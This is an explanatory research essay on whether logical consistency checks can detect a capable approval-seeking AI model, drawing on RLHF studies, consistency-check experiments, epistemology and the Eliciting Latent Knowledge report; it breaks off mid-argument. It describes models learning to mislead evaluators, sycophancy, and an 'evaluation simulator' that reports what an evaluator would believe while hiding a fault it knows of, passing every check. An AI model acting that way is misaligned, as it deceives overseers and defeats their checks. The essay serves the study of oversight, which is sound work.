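# How a capable approval-seeking model could pass logical consistency checks

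## What logical consistency checks test

A consistency check tests whether an AI model's answers to related questions obey a rule of logic or probability, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For example, a researcher might ask a model how likely a party is to win the next election and, in a separate conversation, how likely the party is not to win. The two probabilities should add up to 1. If they add up to 1.3, the researcher knows before the election that at least one of them is wrong. Researchers use these checks when they lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the model under test. They lack it for forecasts of distant events, many legal judgements, and positions in a game that the model plays better than any person.

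These are also the questions on which training does least to make a model truthful, because of where the training signal comes from.

### Training on approval

A common way to turn a raw language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or grade the model's answers. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those grades, then adjust the first model until its answers earn higher predicted grades. The evaluator is the person, group or automated system whose judgement sets the reward, so the truth of an answer affects the reward only through the evaluator's opinion of whether it is true.

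Two very different models would do well under such training. An honest reporter gives its own best estimate of what is true, while an approval-seeking model gives the answer it predicts the evaluator will rate highly. If the evaluator has a calculator, both models will answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24. On any question that the model can answer and the evaluator judges correctly, the true answer is also the approved one, so both models earn the same reward and more training on such questions cannot separate them. Their answers differ only where the evaluator is wrong, and there the training rewards the approval-seeking model.

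Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, both with known answers, then asked people to judge the output within time limits of three minutes per passage question and ten per program. RLHF raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The mechanism is clearest in the programming task, where a program earned full marks for passing the two simplest unit tests, a stand-in for how the human judges actually checked code. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the judges' own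 tests.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also explains this formally, starting from the standard training objective, which maximises reward while penalising drift from the original model. The objective's ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the optimisation, and rescales so that the total is 1. Whatever is over-represented among high-reward responses therefore becomes more common. Under weak optimisation, agreement with a user's false belief on a given prompt rises if agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. The effect shrinks towards zero if the original model almost always corrects the user, because agreeing responses then have very little probability to multiply.

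Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery in today's models comes from this source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy (telling users what they already believe or want to hear) through the training stages of three model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Sycophancy grew between the raw model and the finished one in all three, but the stages that used preference data added little or none of it. Raters also don't always prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that people in two well-known preference datasets often favoured the more validating response, while people in a third often marked it down. So the incentive exists wherever evaluators err in a predictable direction, but the use of human ratings isn't enough to show that a particular model seeks approval. That requires testing the model, and on the questions that matter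 the evaluator can't simply grade the answers as right or wrong.

### How a check works

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test models whose abilities exceed those of their examiners. The tester picks questions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that satisfy a relation P, which a human can verify. If P holds, the true answers must satisfy a second relation Q, whatever those answers are. The tester asks the model each question separately, computes a violation score for how far the replies fall short of Q, and compares the score with a threshold. For forecasting questions, the paper scales every score to run from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.2 as a strong violation.

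Their four forecasting checks are easy to work through by hand. (The questions below are theirs, the probabilities invented.)

In a negation check, the probabilities a model gives to "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" and "Will half or less of the US Senate be women in 2035?" must sum to 1. The score is how far the sum is from 1. Answers of 0.15 and 0.60 sum to 0.75, so they score 0.25, which is a strong violation.

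Paraphrase checks test whether a model gives the same probability when a question is reworded. For example, its reply should be the same for whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will "fall below 50%" by 2035 and whether it will "drop under 50%" before 2035. The score is the gap between the highest and lowest replies across all the wordings, so replies of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55 give a score of 0.25.

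In a monotonicity check, a model might be asked, for example, to predict the men's 100-metre world record as of 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Any answers are consistent as long as the times never get slower. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the answers and the required order, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a complete reversal.

One check uses Bayes' rule. Let A be the Republican candidate winning a presidential election and B the same party winning the popular vote. The probability that both happen equals P(A given B) × P(B) and also P(B given A) × P(A). Suppose a model answers 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.9 for A given B, and 0.6 for B given A. The first product is 0.36 and the second is 0.30. The score is the square root of the difference, about 0.24.

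The threshold of 0.2 is stricter for some of the four checks than for others. A model that puts two neighbouring years of the sprint record in the wrong order has made an impossible forecast, yet it scores only 0.05. In the Bayes check, a gap of 0.04 between the two products is enough to score 0.2. Failure rates are therefore better for comparing two models on the same check than for comparing one check with another.

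Examiners can detect a violation without an answer key. If the replies break a rule that the true answers must obey, at least one reply is wrong, even if the model knows far more about the subject than its examiners. This is the central claim of Fluri and colleagues, and it is sound. The check does not identify which reply is wrong.

### The 2023 experiments

One test used chess, where machines were already superhuman. It ran Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), on 400,000 positions from master-level games and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win, so the score should stay the same. It should also stay the same when the two players' set-ups are swapped, and after a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends.

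Leela was consistent most of the time. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the artificial positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. The rare failures could be large. In one position from a real game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but the estimate fell to zero after that move was played. Increasing the search per evaluation eightfold cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, so consistency improved with playing strength, but slowly.

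Sampling positions at random is a poor way to find failures this rare. The same researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 random boards, keeps those on which the engine contradicts itself most, recombines and alters them, and repeats. For the same number of boards, this raised the share with serious failures (evaluation gaps above 0.75) from 0.01% to 0.09%, though gaps above 0.05 became less common. Targeted search also helped with a model that predicts whether a case involves a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the model's verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most overturned half of its findings of no violation.

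The forecasting test used 380 questions in 1,220 variants. This table gives the share of question sets on which each of OpenAI's models committed a strong violation:

| Check | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on three of the checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule, where it failed 30 of 51 sets. With the models' randomness turned up, GPT-4 failed 74.5% of the Bayes' rule sets and its predecessor failed 64.7%. Randomness alone does not explain the failures. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked the identical question four times, its answers disagreed strongly in about 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

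They also prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and keep its two answers complementary. Negation failures dropped from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes failures did not improve. The experiment is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that training a model to pass a few checks would also make it generally coherent, meaning that its whole set of answers obeys all the rules of logic and probability that apply to it.

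In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release 1,560 suspects, based on their real records and on versions the authors had altered to be better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same person with a worse record. The authors attribute the low rate to the simplicity of the files. With only a few features to consider, a model can apply a crude rule consistently, whether or not the rule is legally sound.

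### Consistency in current models

All of these systems date from 2023, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. More recent measurements show improvement, and the remaining failures occur mostly where the logical connection between the questions is less obvious.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability. A typical item asks whether a textile plant will close. Three news sources have reported on it, and the model has to judge from their track records which of them are careful. In separate conversations, it gives the probability of closure, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful and if it is not. The correct values satisfy the law: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figure implied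 by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Every model was close to perfect on elementary checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the alternatives sum to 1. But on the hardest items, which described the evidence in words and chained several claims together, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were off by the equivalent of about 15 to 20 points in the middle of the scale. The 2023 expectation that more complex checks would keep revealing faults after simple ones stopped has held up fairly well.

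In practice, models still break even simple rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) examined a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news search. The forecaster's answers violated negation and monotonicity, and when exactly one of a set of outcomes had to happen, its probabilities for them did not sum to 1. A smaller model trained to reconcile related forecasts, using the reasoning behind each, reduced violations by 82 to 90% and made the forecasts 9.3% more accurate on a standard error measure. A language model without this training, used in the same role, removed every measured violation but made the forecasts 4% worse.

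Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave several models 350 logic questions, each in five versions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of cases. Their scoring relies on known answers, so the test is related to a consistency check but isn't one. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which covers three model families, found that larger models often did worse on some rules, including transitivity. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to forecast, its violations fell by 15% overall on one measure, but its consistency under negation got worse.

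The most complete score is based on betting. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets against it is guaranteed to make money. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the largest such guaranteed profit as its violation score. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return landing in one band, 0.3833 to the band next to it, and 0.8167 to the two bands together. The separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each part and sells a third of a unit of the whole is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011. Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, a hundredfold range. Forecast accuracy varied far less, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

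In one side experiment, they listed all fourteen events in a single query, and the incoherence of their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, nearly vanished. A serious check therefore keeps the questions in separate conversations. In another experiment, they added irrelevant remarks from the user to the prompt. Coherence suffered most when the user confessed optimism about the stock or offered an uninformed guess ("my gut says the probability is around 70%"). A model that seeks approval clumsily, by bending each answer towards whoever is asking, would fail in this way. So would a model that is merely distractible, and a remark about a phone battery at 70% also reduced coherence.

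### What does a pass show?

Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency tests might one day catch dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. But they cautioned that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Potash's data give some support for treating a good score as a sign of accuracy, since within each of the seven models tested, the answers with larger inconsistencies were also further from the truth. This is partly arithmetic, because two figures far apart cannot both be close to the correct one.

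The same arithmetic cannot show that two figures are correct when they agree. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a small model that would have ranked best on coherence alone, though it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the problems. Such abstention is easy to spot. A capable approval-seeking model would commit to an answer every time, and it would have good reason to avoid contradictions because evaluators dislike them. If that model and an honest reporter both pass every check, the examiner still cannot tell from the results whether either is telling the truth.

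## Why truth requires consistency but consistency does not establish truth

Facts cannot contradict one another, so if yes-or-no answers are contradictory, at least one must be false. It is less obvious in what sense incoherent probability forecasts must be wrong, because a forecast of 30% isn't refuted whether the event happens or not.

### Incoherent forecasts are needlessly inaccurate

Scoring forecasts by their squared error gives one reason why truth requires consistency. The total error is the sum, over all questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A, its total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A happens, because the two terms just swap places. A model that gives 0.5 to each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The first model could therefore have reduced its error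 without learning anything about A.

For any such pair that adds up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each answer reduces the total error by e²/2, whatever happens. In this case, the reduction is 0.02.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem, which it credits to de Finetti and several later authors. The theorem covers squared error and every other continuous scoring rule that is strictly proper, meaning that a coherent forecaster expects the best score only by reporting its actual probabilities. Under any such rule, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent set has such an alternative. The philosopher James Joyce used this kind of result in 1998 to argue that rationality requires coherence: if the aim of a degree of confidence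 is to be close to the truth, an incoherent set is needlessly inaccurate.

The guarantee is only that some coherent forecast beats giving 0.6 to both A and not-A. Many coherent forecasts can do much worse. A model that gives 0.99 to A and 0.01 to not-A is coherent, but if A is false its error is 1.96, almost four times that of the 0.6 forecast.

The theorem is also little help in repairing an inconsistent forecast. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson describe a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of landing heads. A forecaster gives 0.7 to heads, which is right, and 0.6 to tails. Cutting tails to 0.3 is the obvious repair, but it raises the error from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin lands tails. The only coherent forecasts with a lower error than the original whichever way the coin lands give heads a probability between about 0.53 and 0.57. An examiner who corrects an inconsistent model by compromising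 between its answers can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one.

All this assumes that the answers don't affect the facts. Suppose an examiner asks a trusted model, in two separate conversations, whether a bank will fail this month. Reading "yes" may lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure, while reading "no" may lead them to leave it in the bank. Each answer would come true if published, so the two could contradict each other without either being a mistake. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't handle such forecasts.

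### An inconsistent model may still be honest

Outside such cases, a violation proves that the model has made an error, but not that it has said anything it doesn't believe.

In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, a sensible person asked about each ticket in turn will say that it will lose. Together these answers contradict the fact that one ticket wins, yet 999 of them are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition under which this is the best policy. If R is how good a true belief is and W is how bad a false one is, a person facing n tickets should believe that each will lose as long as W is less than (n − 1) × R. With 1,000 tickets, the person has reason to stop believing this of every ticket only if a false belief is at least 999 times as bad as a true one is good. The contradiction disappears if the examiner asks for each ticket's probability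 of winning, since 1,000 answers of 0.001 add up to 1. Some inconsistencies therefore arise because a yes-or-no answer leaves out the person's uncertainty.

Other inconsistencies come from the limits of reasoning. A mathematician might be 95% confident in a set of assumptions and only 50% confident in a conjecture that, unknown to her, follows from them. She has broken a rule of probability, and she could only have been sure of avoiding the mistake by finding the proof. Language models make the same kind of mistake on much easier problems. GPT-4 failed more than half of its Bayes checks in 2023, and a hidden motive isn't needed to explain those failures.

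### Ten questions about a pumping station

Suppose a model monitors a remote pumping station that the examiner can't visit. The examiner asks whether the pump is running, whether the door is locked, and whether the tank is full. None of these facts depends on the others. The examiner then asks seven compound questions about the same facts. In truth, the pump is running and the door is locked, but the tank isn't full.

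| Question | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pump running? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the door locked? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the tank full? | No | No | **Yes** |
| Pump running and door locked? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump running and tank full? | No | No | **Yes** |
| Door locked and tank full? | No | No | **Yes** |
| Pump running or door locked? | Yes | **No** | Yes |
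| Pump running or tank full? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Door locked or tank full? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three? | No | No | **Yes** |

Model 1 has all the correct facts but makes one mistake, so it gets nine answers right and fails the consistency check. Model 2 gets only six answers right but passes, because it reasons without error from a false premise about the tank.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the answer sheet. In a consistent sheet, the first three answers determine the other seven, so only 2³ = 8 sheets are consistent, and one of those is entirely true. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass the check only once in 128 attempts on average, so the check is good at catching careless answers. But it can't distinguish the true sheet from the seven consistent sheets that contain falsehoods.

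Adding more compound questions makes the examiner more certain that the model has a single picture of the station, but doesn't show whether that picture is accurate. With a hundred questions about the same three facts, there are about 10³⁰ possible answer sheets, but still only eight consistent ones.

The same is true of probabilities. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the possible states of the pump and the tank: 0.90 for running and full, 0.02 for running and not full, 0.05 for stopped and full, and 0.03 for stopped and not full. It answers every question by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the answer is yes, so it gives 0.92 to the pump running and 0.95 to the tank being full. It passes the negation check because the four probabilities add up to 1. It passes the Bayes check because both products equal 0.90, the probability it gave to running and full together.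 Every rule of probability holds for sums like these, so a model that answers this way passes any probability check, whatever distribution it starts from. This distribution gives only a 2% probability to the station's actual state, in which the pump is running and the tank is not full. A bettor could not guarantee a profit against the model without knowing something about the station, but could win easily after looking inside the tank.

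In practice, passing the checks does not even establish that a model is consistent, because no examiner can ask every question. Fluri and colleagues note that proving consistency is computationally hard for most properties.

### What a failure and a pass are worth as evidence

A result can change the odds that a model is an approval-seeker rather than an honest reporter, even if it proves neither. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often approval-seeking models produce that result divided by how often honest reporters do.

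Suppose honest reporters fail a certain check 1% of the time and approval-seeking models fail it 5% of the time. (These rates are invented; nobody has measured the real ones.) An approval-seeking model is then five times as likely to fail as an honest one, so an examiner who started at even odds should conclude after a failure that there is an 83% chance the model seeks approval. A pass should lower the chance only from 50% to 49%, because approval-seeking models pass almost as often as honest ones (95% versus 99%).

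If the checks were independent, 39 passes would cancel out one failure, so a long test could in principle make up for the weakness of each result. But a model that passes one check because it is good at avoiding contradictions will probably pass the next for the same reason. Suppose half of all approval-seeking models are clumsy and fail 10% of the time, and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is still 5%. If an examiner treats 100 straight passes as independent, they seem to favour honesty by 62 to 1. But almost none of the clumsy models would pass all 100 checks, all of the capable ones would, and 63% of the honest ones would have failed at least once. A perfect record therefore slightly favours approval-seeking, by about 1.4 to 1.

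Some advocates of consistency checks expect that as models improve, failures will become rarer but will be stronger evidence of lying. A weak model contradicts itself mainly because it reasons badly, so a contradiction from a model that reasons well has fewer innocent explanations. The next table, again with invented rates, shows what this would mean for both results.

| Models | Honest reporters fail | Approval-seeking models fail | A failure favours approval-seeking by | A pass favours honesty by |
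|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 34% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Stronger | 1% | 5% | 5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| Very strong | 0.1% | 1% | 10 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

The claim about failures holds here, but passes become nearly worthless as evidence against approval-seeking, because nearly all very strong approval-seeking models pass. If these models fail a fraction q of the time, a pass reduces the odds that a model is approval-seeking by at most that fraction, even if honest models never fail. Failures are informative but rare, and with equal numbers of very strong honest and approval-seeking models, an examiner would run about 180 checks for each failure.

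The table also depends on the assumption that approval-seeking models keep failing more often than honest ones, which is the weak point in the argument. Fluri and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they hope that checks might catch dishonest answers. If a capable model is as consistent when it caters to an evaluator as when it answers honestly, the two failure rates are the same and a failure gives no evidence about motive. If approval-seeking models take more care to avoid contradictions, a failure could even be evidence of honesty.

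### The same dispute in philosophy

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, so knowledge needs no foundation of beliefs justified on their own. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Erik Olsson, a prominent critic of the view, describes the alternative-systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it, as with the eight consistent answer sheets. If coherence were enough, a person would be justified in believing whichever system she happened to hold.

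Coherentists usually mean more by "coherence" than the absence of contradiction. Laurence BonJour, whose 1985 book became the standard defence of the view, also required that beliefs support one another, not split into unconnected groups, and leave few anomalies unexplained. These conditions rule out a collection of unrelated claims, but a well-plotted detective novel can meet them even though its story is invented.

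BonJour's main reply to the objection relied on input from the world. Some beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous": a person looks up and finds herself believing that there is a red book on the desk, without having inferred it from anything. He required a system to give weight to such beliefs, and he argued that if it stays coherent over the long run as they keep arriving, the most likely explanation is that it is roughly true. An invented system would soon conflict with new observations, because the person who holds it can't choose what she will see next. This is a good reply, but it concedes that coherence needs observation to eliminate rival systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* points out that BonJour himself did not consider coherence sufficient for justification. A check that compares a model's answers only with its other answers has no equivalent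 input from the world.

### Can agreement create credibility?

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become highly probable, because they would be unlikely to hit on the same falsehood. Lewis thought this worked only if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with, but BonJour thought they needed none.

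Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson, more generally, in 2002 showed that Lewis was right, on the usual definition of independence. Agreement between witnesses makes a story more probable only if each report already has some credibility on its own. If one witness's report leaves the probability of the story unchanged, that witness must be just as likely to give the report when the story is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. If each witness is instead 60% likely to give the report when the story is true and 40% likely when it is false, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a story with a 10% chance of being true rises to 14% after one report and 20% after two.

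A latent fact is one that the evaluator cannot observe, though the model may know it. If an approval-seeking model answers with whatever the evaluator would believe, and the evaluator has the same evidence whether the fact is true or false, the model gives the same answer in both cases. Its answer is therefore not evidence about the fact, and more answers produced the same way add no evidence, even if they all agree.

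Some philosophers reject the proof's definitions. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, reads BonJour as meaning only that a single report leaves the story no more likely than not. On that reading, agreement can make a story much more probable. If one report raises its probability from 10% to 50%, a second independent one raises it to 90%. But a witness whose report has that effect is already quite credible in the ordinary sense, so the result does little to show that truth can be extracted from uninformative sources. Huemer later changed his mind and proposed a different definition of independence, under which agreement between individually useless reports can sometimes be evidence. He showed that this is possible, but not that it follows from his conditions.

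### When a more coherent story is less likely to be true

Suppose the witnesses are credible and independent. Is the more coherent of two stories at least the more probable one, other things being equal? Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, provided that the measure depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report. (Olsson's version sets aside trivial measures that give the same score whatever those probabilities are.)

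Bovens and Hartmann's strategy was to find two sets of claims whose order changes with the reliability of the witnesses. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two stories have three parts each, and each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. The remaining possibilities differ. In the first story, there is a 30% chance that exactly one part is false and a 60% chance that all three are. In the other, there is a 15% chance that one part is false and a 75% chance that two are. Three witnesses confirm one part each. They always confirm a part that is true, and they confirm a false part with probability x. Once all three have spoken, the probability that the whole story is true is:

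- first story: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3x + 0.6x³)
- other story: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.15x + 0.75x²)

With good witnesses (x = 0.1), the results are 77% for the first story and 82% for the second. With poor ones (x = 0.5), they are 31% and 28%, which reverses the order. A coherence measure depends only on the stories, so it must rank them the same way in both cases, and that ranking will be wrong in one of them.

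An examiner would need to know how reliable the source is before using coherence to rank its stories, but reliability is what the examiner is trying to find out. The examiner could instead treat coherence as evidence that the source is reliable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found in 2007 that this works for some measures of coherence in a simple standard case, but Schubert proved in 2012 that no measure makes it work in general.

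These theorems rule out a guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, but coherence and probability may still tend to go together. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the set rated more coherent was also more probable in most cases, for almost all the established measures of coherence. Other critics argue that the proofs hold too little fixed when they compare one set of claims with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed would make coherence a guide to truth by definition. Even Olsson, who wrote *Against Coherence* (2005), accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to revise beliefs.

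## How modelling an idealised evaluator produces coherent answers

An evaluation simulator is a model that answers with what the evaluator would judge true. It can pass consistency checks by simulating an idealised evaluator, who reasons without contradiction but has only the evidence the real evaluator has. Many coherent sets of answers contain falsehoods, and among these, training on approval favours the answers the evaluator would give after careful thought.

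### Why copying real raters isn't enough

The simplest approval-seeking model would predict the typical rater's verdict on each question separately. It would soon contradict itself, even if no individual rater did. Suppose three engineers look at a failed server and answer three questions:

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the disk faulty? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
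| Is the network cable faulty? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are both faulty? | Yes | No | No | No |

Each rater is consistent, but a model that has learned the majority verdicts will answer that the disk is faulty, that the cable is faulty, and that they are not both faulty.

Developers could add a penalty for contradictions. Suppose raters give a 60% chance to an event and, in separate conversations, a 60% chance to its not happening. The model gives these probabilities p and q. Its loss is (p − 0.6)² + (q − 0.6)² for departing from the raters, plus λ(p + q − 1)² for contradicting itself, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The total loss is smallest when both answers equal 0.6 − 0.2λ/(1 + 2λ). With no penalty, the model copies the raters' 0.6. It answers about 0.53 at λ = 1 and about 0.505 at λ = 10, and its answers approach 0.5 as the penalty grows. The penalty pushes the model towards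 the coherent answers nearest to what the raters said, regardless of the event's true probability.

Consistency pressure tends to remove scattered mistakes and preserve those that follow from a shared false belief. In the pumping-station example, Model 1 made one slip in ten answers. If raters made the same slip, the nearest coherent answer sheet would be the true one, because it differs from theirs in one answer and every other coherent sheet differs in at least four. If the raters instead wrongly believed that the tank was full and reasoned correctly from there, as Model 2 did, their sheet would contain four false answers but no contradiction, so the penalty would leave all four in place.

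An examiner can draw thousands of related questions from a few facts, and the model can't predict which will come next, so repairing its answers one pair at a time would be impractical. It could instead keep a single belief state, meaning one assignment of probabilities to the ways the world might be, and compute every answer from it. The answers would then be coherent by construction, as with the pumping-station probabilities.

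The penalty allows these beliefs to be either the model's own, which would make the model an honest reporter, or those of a careful person with the evaluator's evidence. The rest of the reward depends on the evaluator's opinion, so it favours the evaluator's beliefs wherever the two differ.

### A hidden software fault

Suppose a model reviews a software release and is 95% confident that it contains a serious fault. The model has noticed that the test suite never runs the code where the fault lies, but the evaluator sees only that every test passed. Before the tests, a careful evaluator might have put the chance of a fault at 20% and expected the tests to miss one fault in five. After a clean run, an evaluator who doesn't know about the untested code would correctly lower that chance to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%.

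The model and the idealised evaluator both assign a 60% probability to an outage if the fault is there and 2% if it isn't. The honest reporter therefore gives an outage a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 57.1%, while the evaluation simulator gives it 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 4.9%.

| Question | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the release contain the fault? | 95% | 5% |
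| Will there be an outage, if it does? | 60% | 60% |
| Will there be an outage, if it doesn't? | 2% | 2% |
| Will there be a fault and an outage? | 57% | 3% |
| Will there be an outage? | 57.1% | 4.9% |
| Will there be no outage? | 42.9% | 95.1% |
| Is there a fault, if an outage occurs? | 99.8% | 61.2% |

Both columns pass every check because each comes from a single probability distribution. For Bayes' rule, the honest reporter's two products are 0.60 × 0.95 and 0.998 × 0.571, which both come to 0.57. The simulator's are 0.60 × 0.05 and 0.612 × 0.049, which both come to 0.03.

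The simulator also responds to new evidence as a reasonable person would. Given news of an outage, it raises its probability of a fault from 5% to 61%.

Training would favour the simulator. An evaluator who believes the chance of an outage is 4.9%, and who scores forecasts by squared error, expects an error of 0.047 from the simulator's answer of 4.9%. The same evaluator expects an error of 0.319, almost seven times as large, from the honest forecast of 57.1%.

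### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described both kinds of model under older names. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions. Some sequences of actions let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the reporter has access to that information.

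"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The direct translator (the honest reporter) looks up the relevant variables in the predictor's network and converts them into human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator (an evaluation simulator) uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

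People can train the reporter only on cases they can label with confidence. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in those cases, so both fit the data perfectly. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

One possible remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, as the developers intended.

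But a reporter could instead get the answer right by simulating an observer who patiently checks all 100 weaknesses. This idealised evaluator has the human's concepts and evidence but reasons better than any actual human. It fails only when an attack depends on something outside those concepts, such as corrupting memory through a physical effect that people don't understand. The better data improved the simulated evaluator without making the model honest.

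Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to extend human understanding. They worry that training may discover some knowledge using far fewer resources than any process of explanation would need. For example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train than a network that only predicts how proteins fold. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the available resources allow and still leave out information the predictor has learned.

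### Evaluators better than any in training

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them.

In one family of proposals, developers would train a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, labelled H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), the best judgements the developers can obtain. If judgements further along the series would eventually converge on the truth, a model that learned the trend might extrapolate to the truth.

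As a counterexample, the model might learn H(M), where M is greater than N, and simulate an evaluator that is better than any it was trained on but still imperfect. In the software example, H(N) might be an engineer who skims the test results and H(M) one who analyses them flawlessly. Developers would see the model outperform their best engineer and might take this as a sign that it was reporting the truth. But neither engineer has looked at which code the tests run, so H(M) misses the fault too.

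Developers could label every training example with its evaluator's number, then ask the model for the verdict of an evaluator with a very high number. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simplest way for a model to learn such data is to model the process that produced it, so there is no reason to expect good answers for a number that the process could never have produced. It also doubted that requiring several reporters to agree, or hiding part of the input from the model, would help.

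### Looking consistent across many cases

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistency and gave one of the better arguments for it. A simple human simulator's answers can each look reasonable and still form a suspicious pattern across many cases.

Suppose some of the vault's actions repeatedly read the same memory location. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, so it assigns a 49% chance of tampering to these actions. A human sees nothing unusual about them and assigns 1%. Both assign a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The predictor therefore assigns about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe.

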